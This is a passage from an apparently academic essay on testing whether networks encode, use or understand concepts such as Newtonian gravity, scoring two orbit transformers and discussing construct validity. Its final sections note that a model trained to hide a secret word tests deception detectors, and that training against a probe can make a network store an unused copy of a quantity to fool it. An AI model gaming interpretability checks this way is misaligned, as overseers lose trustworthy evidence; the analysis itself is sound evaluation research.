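| 6b. Add a third body | The network adds pulls together | Its rule works only for one sun | Ellipse fitting, memorised orbits |
| 6c. Show it orbits under a 1/r³ force | It applies the inverse-square law even where the law is wrong | It uses a more flexible rule | Continuing the curve |
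| 7. Ask for an explanation after changing an internal value | The explanation and the prediction depend on the same value | They may come from separate calculations | Repeating the law from memory |

Kneifl and colleagues provide a good example of the controls in step 5. They edited the activations of video generators along a probe's direction to make a rolling ball go right instead of left. They counted only videos in which the ball rolled left without the edit and kept the random starting noise the same, so any change in the ball's direction was due to the edit. In every model, the edit worked much more often than a control or the text prompt. But the ball's direction was the simplest target for which they found a usable edit, and it is much simpler than a law linking several quantities.

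*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which the researcher edits a model's hidden state once and the model must then predict the altered future without further edits. For gravity, one edit to the star's mass should change the entire remaining orbit. This test suits models that carry a state forward from step to step. A transformer uses the earlier orbital positions again at every step and could recompute the original mass from them, so the evaluator would have to repeat the edit.

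In step 6, the network's input has to show the change. If the sun's mass is doubled, the input must include three positions from after the change, and the test is fair only if the network was trained on stars of many masses.

The third body must also appear in the input, along with its mass or enough of its effects to work out the mass. Suppose the sun is at (0, 0), a planet is at (1, 0) and a body with a quarter of the sun's mass appears at (1.5, 0). The body's pull on the planet is 0.25/0.5², or 1, equal and opposite to the sun's. For that moment the planet should move in a straight line, which doesn't fit any ellipse around the sun.

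On the 1/r³ test, an orbit network that uses Newton's law should give the wrong answer. Suppose the force is 1/r³ in units where the sun's normal pull at 1 AU is 1. A planet on a circular orbit at 2 AU then moves at half the earth's speed. Under the inverse-square law, that speed is too slow for a circular orbit, so a network that uses that law should predict that the planet falls to 0.67 AU. A network that continues the curve should keep the planet close to its circle, at least for a while. It would predict better, but it would fail the test for Newton's law. A language model that has read about the new force should use the new law and get the answer right.

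Step 7 mainly concerns models that can write. Evaluators should check that a wrong answer isn't just an arithmetic error, for example by testing the arithmetic separately. They should also avoid using only convenient numbers. Bean and colleagues point out that questions from an exam that bans calculators have numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so the scores don't predict performance on larger numbers. Distances of 1, 2 and 4 AU also make the arithmetic easy, so a good test would include some like 2.7 AU.

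### Encoded, used or understood

The results can support three different verdicts, each limited to the conditions tested.

A concept is *encoded* if a decoder can recover its quantities from the activations on new cases and clearly beats the baselines. Showing this requires steps 3 and 4.

It is *used* if changing those quantities inside the network changes the output as the concept requires. Showing this requires step 5, including edits to values the evaluator didn't use to find where to edit.

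Whether a network *understands* gravity can be judged only in a stated sense of the word, which determines the tests. A network that passed steps 4 and 5 and the tests with new masses would have a strong claim to understand gravity in the sense Freeborn proposes. He doesn't claim this is enough for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding.

A verdict of understanding does not always require the other two. Barman and colleagues treat understanding as an ability, and on that view a network could show understanding by passing steps 6 and 7 even if every probe failed. The evaluator should then say that the verdict rests on behaviour and leave open how the network works.

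### Scoring the two orbit transformers

The table applies the procedure to the network of Vafa and colleagues and to the network that Liu and colleagues gave two past positions. "None reported" means no published result appears to cover the test.

| Step | Vafa and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept | Positions, velocities, masses and force | Force and distance, with the sun's mass fixed |
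| 2. Rivals | Rules of thumb for each task, but no specific rival for orbits | Ellipse fitting |
| 3. Baselines | An ideal learner; later, a probe on raw inputs | None reported for force |
| 3. Pass marks set in advance | None reported | None reported |
| 4. Decoding | Partial pass: correlation of 0.91, against 0.45 from raw inputs | Provisional pass: R² of 0.999 |
| 5. Intervention | None reported | None reported |
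| 6a. Mass changes during an orbit | None reported | None reported |
| 6b. Third body that pulls on the planet | None reported | None reported |
| 6c. 1/r³ force | None reported | None reported |
| 7. What it says and does | Cannot write; poor force predictions after fine-tuning | Cannot write; no task besides orbits reported |

Vafa and colleagues' network made accurate predictions for new solar systems, but those predictions don't pass 6a, because each star's mass stayed the same throughout and a network that fitted ellipses could have been just as accurate. They don't count for 6b either, because the simulated planets didn't pull on one another.

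The partial pass for decoding is based on work by Internò and colleagues. When they ran a formula search on their probe's output, they got 1/r² plus a leftover term that depends on distance and the star's mass. They treat the leftover as noise. But Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the star's mass, and the recovered 1/r² term doesn't change with mass, so the formula supports the dependence on distance but not the dependence on mass. The probe also did worse on some planets in our solar system. Its correlation with the true force fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its average error was about 70% for Uranus.

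The evidence so far indicates that Vafa and colleagues' network encodes force approximately. Liu and colleagues' network probably encodes it more precisely, although a probe on its last two positions and its own prediction might score nearly as well. Neither network has been shown to use force. The easiest missing test is to swap distances inside Liu and colleagues' network, which would require no new training on orbits.

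### How imperfect tests combine

An evaluator usually has several results, none of them decisive. Together, they are stronger evidence if they can't go wrong for the same reason. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 networks use Newton's law, and a test passes 90% of the networks that use the law and 30% of those that don't. Then 180 networks that use the law pass, along with 240 that don't, so the chance that a passing network uses the law is 180/420, or 43%. If two more tests are just as accurate and the errors of all three are independent, about 146 networks that use the law pass every test, along with about 22 that don't, which raises the chance to 87%.

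Now suppose the tests share a flaw. Of the 800 networks that don't use the law, 200 predict positions so accurately that the pull can be read from them as a by-product, and 90% of these pass each test. Only 10% of the other 600 pass each test. The pass rate across all 800 is still 30%, so each test looks as good as before.

| Tests passed | Chance that the network uses the law, independent errors | Same, shared flaw |
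|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 49% |
| 3 | 87% | 50% |

More tests with the same flaw can never raise the chance above 50%, because 200 networks that use the law behave the same way on those tests as 200 that don't. A different kind of test, such as an intervention, can raise it. Suppose the intervention works on 70% of the networks that use the law and on 10% of the others. If it works on a network that has passed the three flawed tests, the chance that the network uses the law rises to 87%. If it doesn't work, the chance drops to 25%.

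Probe scores for the size of the force and for its x and y components probably share this flaw. A formula fitted to a probe's output inherits all the probe's errors, so it can't independently confirm the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues use a correlation between better predictions and better decoding as one of their criteria, but even that could arise because accurate networks make more by-products readable.

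Benchmarks for language models have a similar problem. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that many separate measurements should give a better estimate than one, because their errors tend to average out. A shared influence does not average out. Kearns found that a standard statistical method for extracting abilities from benchmark scores produced one dominant factor that appeared to represent the models' size. A method that accounted for size separately fitted the scores better and predicted results on benchmarks it hadn't used more accurately. For orbits, the shared influence could be accuracy, so an evaluator should compare networks that predict equally well.

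### Concepts with no agreed answer

Evaluators can check a decoded law of gravity against Newton's, but they have no such standard for reasoning or harmlessness. For contested concepts, Bean and colleagues recommend choosing one definition and saying what it leaves out. It can also help to say what doesn't count as the concept, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. If the concept has several parts, evaluators should measure each one separately.

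*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. The causal account, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, requires that the thing measured exist and that changes in it cause changes in the score. The inferential account requires that the evidence justify a particular interpretation and use of the score. On the nomological account, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and a test is valid if its scores show those relations. For example, reasoning should be related to working memory in certain ways.

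Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for language models. He argues that interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as a landmark or addition, and not for anything as broad as reasoning. Borsboom objects that few psychological concepts have relations specific enough to identify them. This objection can be serious. In the case of orbits, the relations between observations of one planet and one sun fit Kepler's and Newton's descriptions equally well. Freiesleben replies that adding tasks is much easier with language models than with people.

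The causal account is practical for gravity because an evaluator can change the hidden quantity. The evaluator can test a score on networks built so that the answer is known, such as one that has to compute a force and another that has to fit an ellipse. A valid score for the use of force should be high for the first and low for the second. The evaluator can also train a series of networks on data in which 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the orbits are around stars of varying mass. A score for the role of mass should rise along the series, while a score for something unrelated should not.

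A good manipulation changes as little as possible besides its target. Liu and colleagues varied the context length, which doesn't meet this standard because a longer context also reduces the need to store recent positions precisely.

The same method can work without an agreed definition. Researchers who disagree about what deception is might still agree that a model trained to hide a secret word is hiding something. A decoder that can't tell this model from the original has failed an easy test. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because concealment that researchers train into a model may look different internally from concealment that arises on its own.

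### Training a model to satisfy the decoder

A probe's score is informative partly because nothing in training rewarded it. Suppose developers start training an orbit network to reduce

prediction error + λ(1 − R²),

where R² is the score of a probe for force and λ sets how much that score matters. The network could satisfy the second term by storing the force in a part of its activations that nothing later uses. In the invented example, networks that don't use the law might then pass the probe test 90% of the time, as often as those that do. A pass would leave the chance that a network uses the law at 20%, where it started.

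Selection can have a weaker form of this effect. If developers train many networks and keep the one with the best probe score, no network has trained on the probe, but the chosen one is more likely to have a misleadingly high score. Bean and colleagues describe a similar process in which researchers trying to improve on a popular benchmark develop techniques that suit its particular tasks, even if they act in good faith. They recommend holding some test questions back. Developers could similarly keep some decoders out of both training and selection. This protection is limited, because if a network stores an unused copy of the force that one probe can read, other probes may be able to read it too.

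If developers instead train the network on interventions, rewarding it for changing its predictions correctly whenever they change its internal value for distance, success means that the network uses that value in the cases they trained on. But success is no longer evidence that it learned to do so from orbits alone. The network could also rely on the value only for the edits seen in training and use another method the rest of the time, so the evaluator would need to test it with new kinds of edits as well as new orbits.
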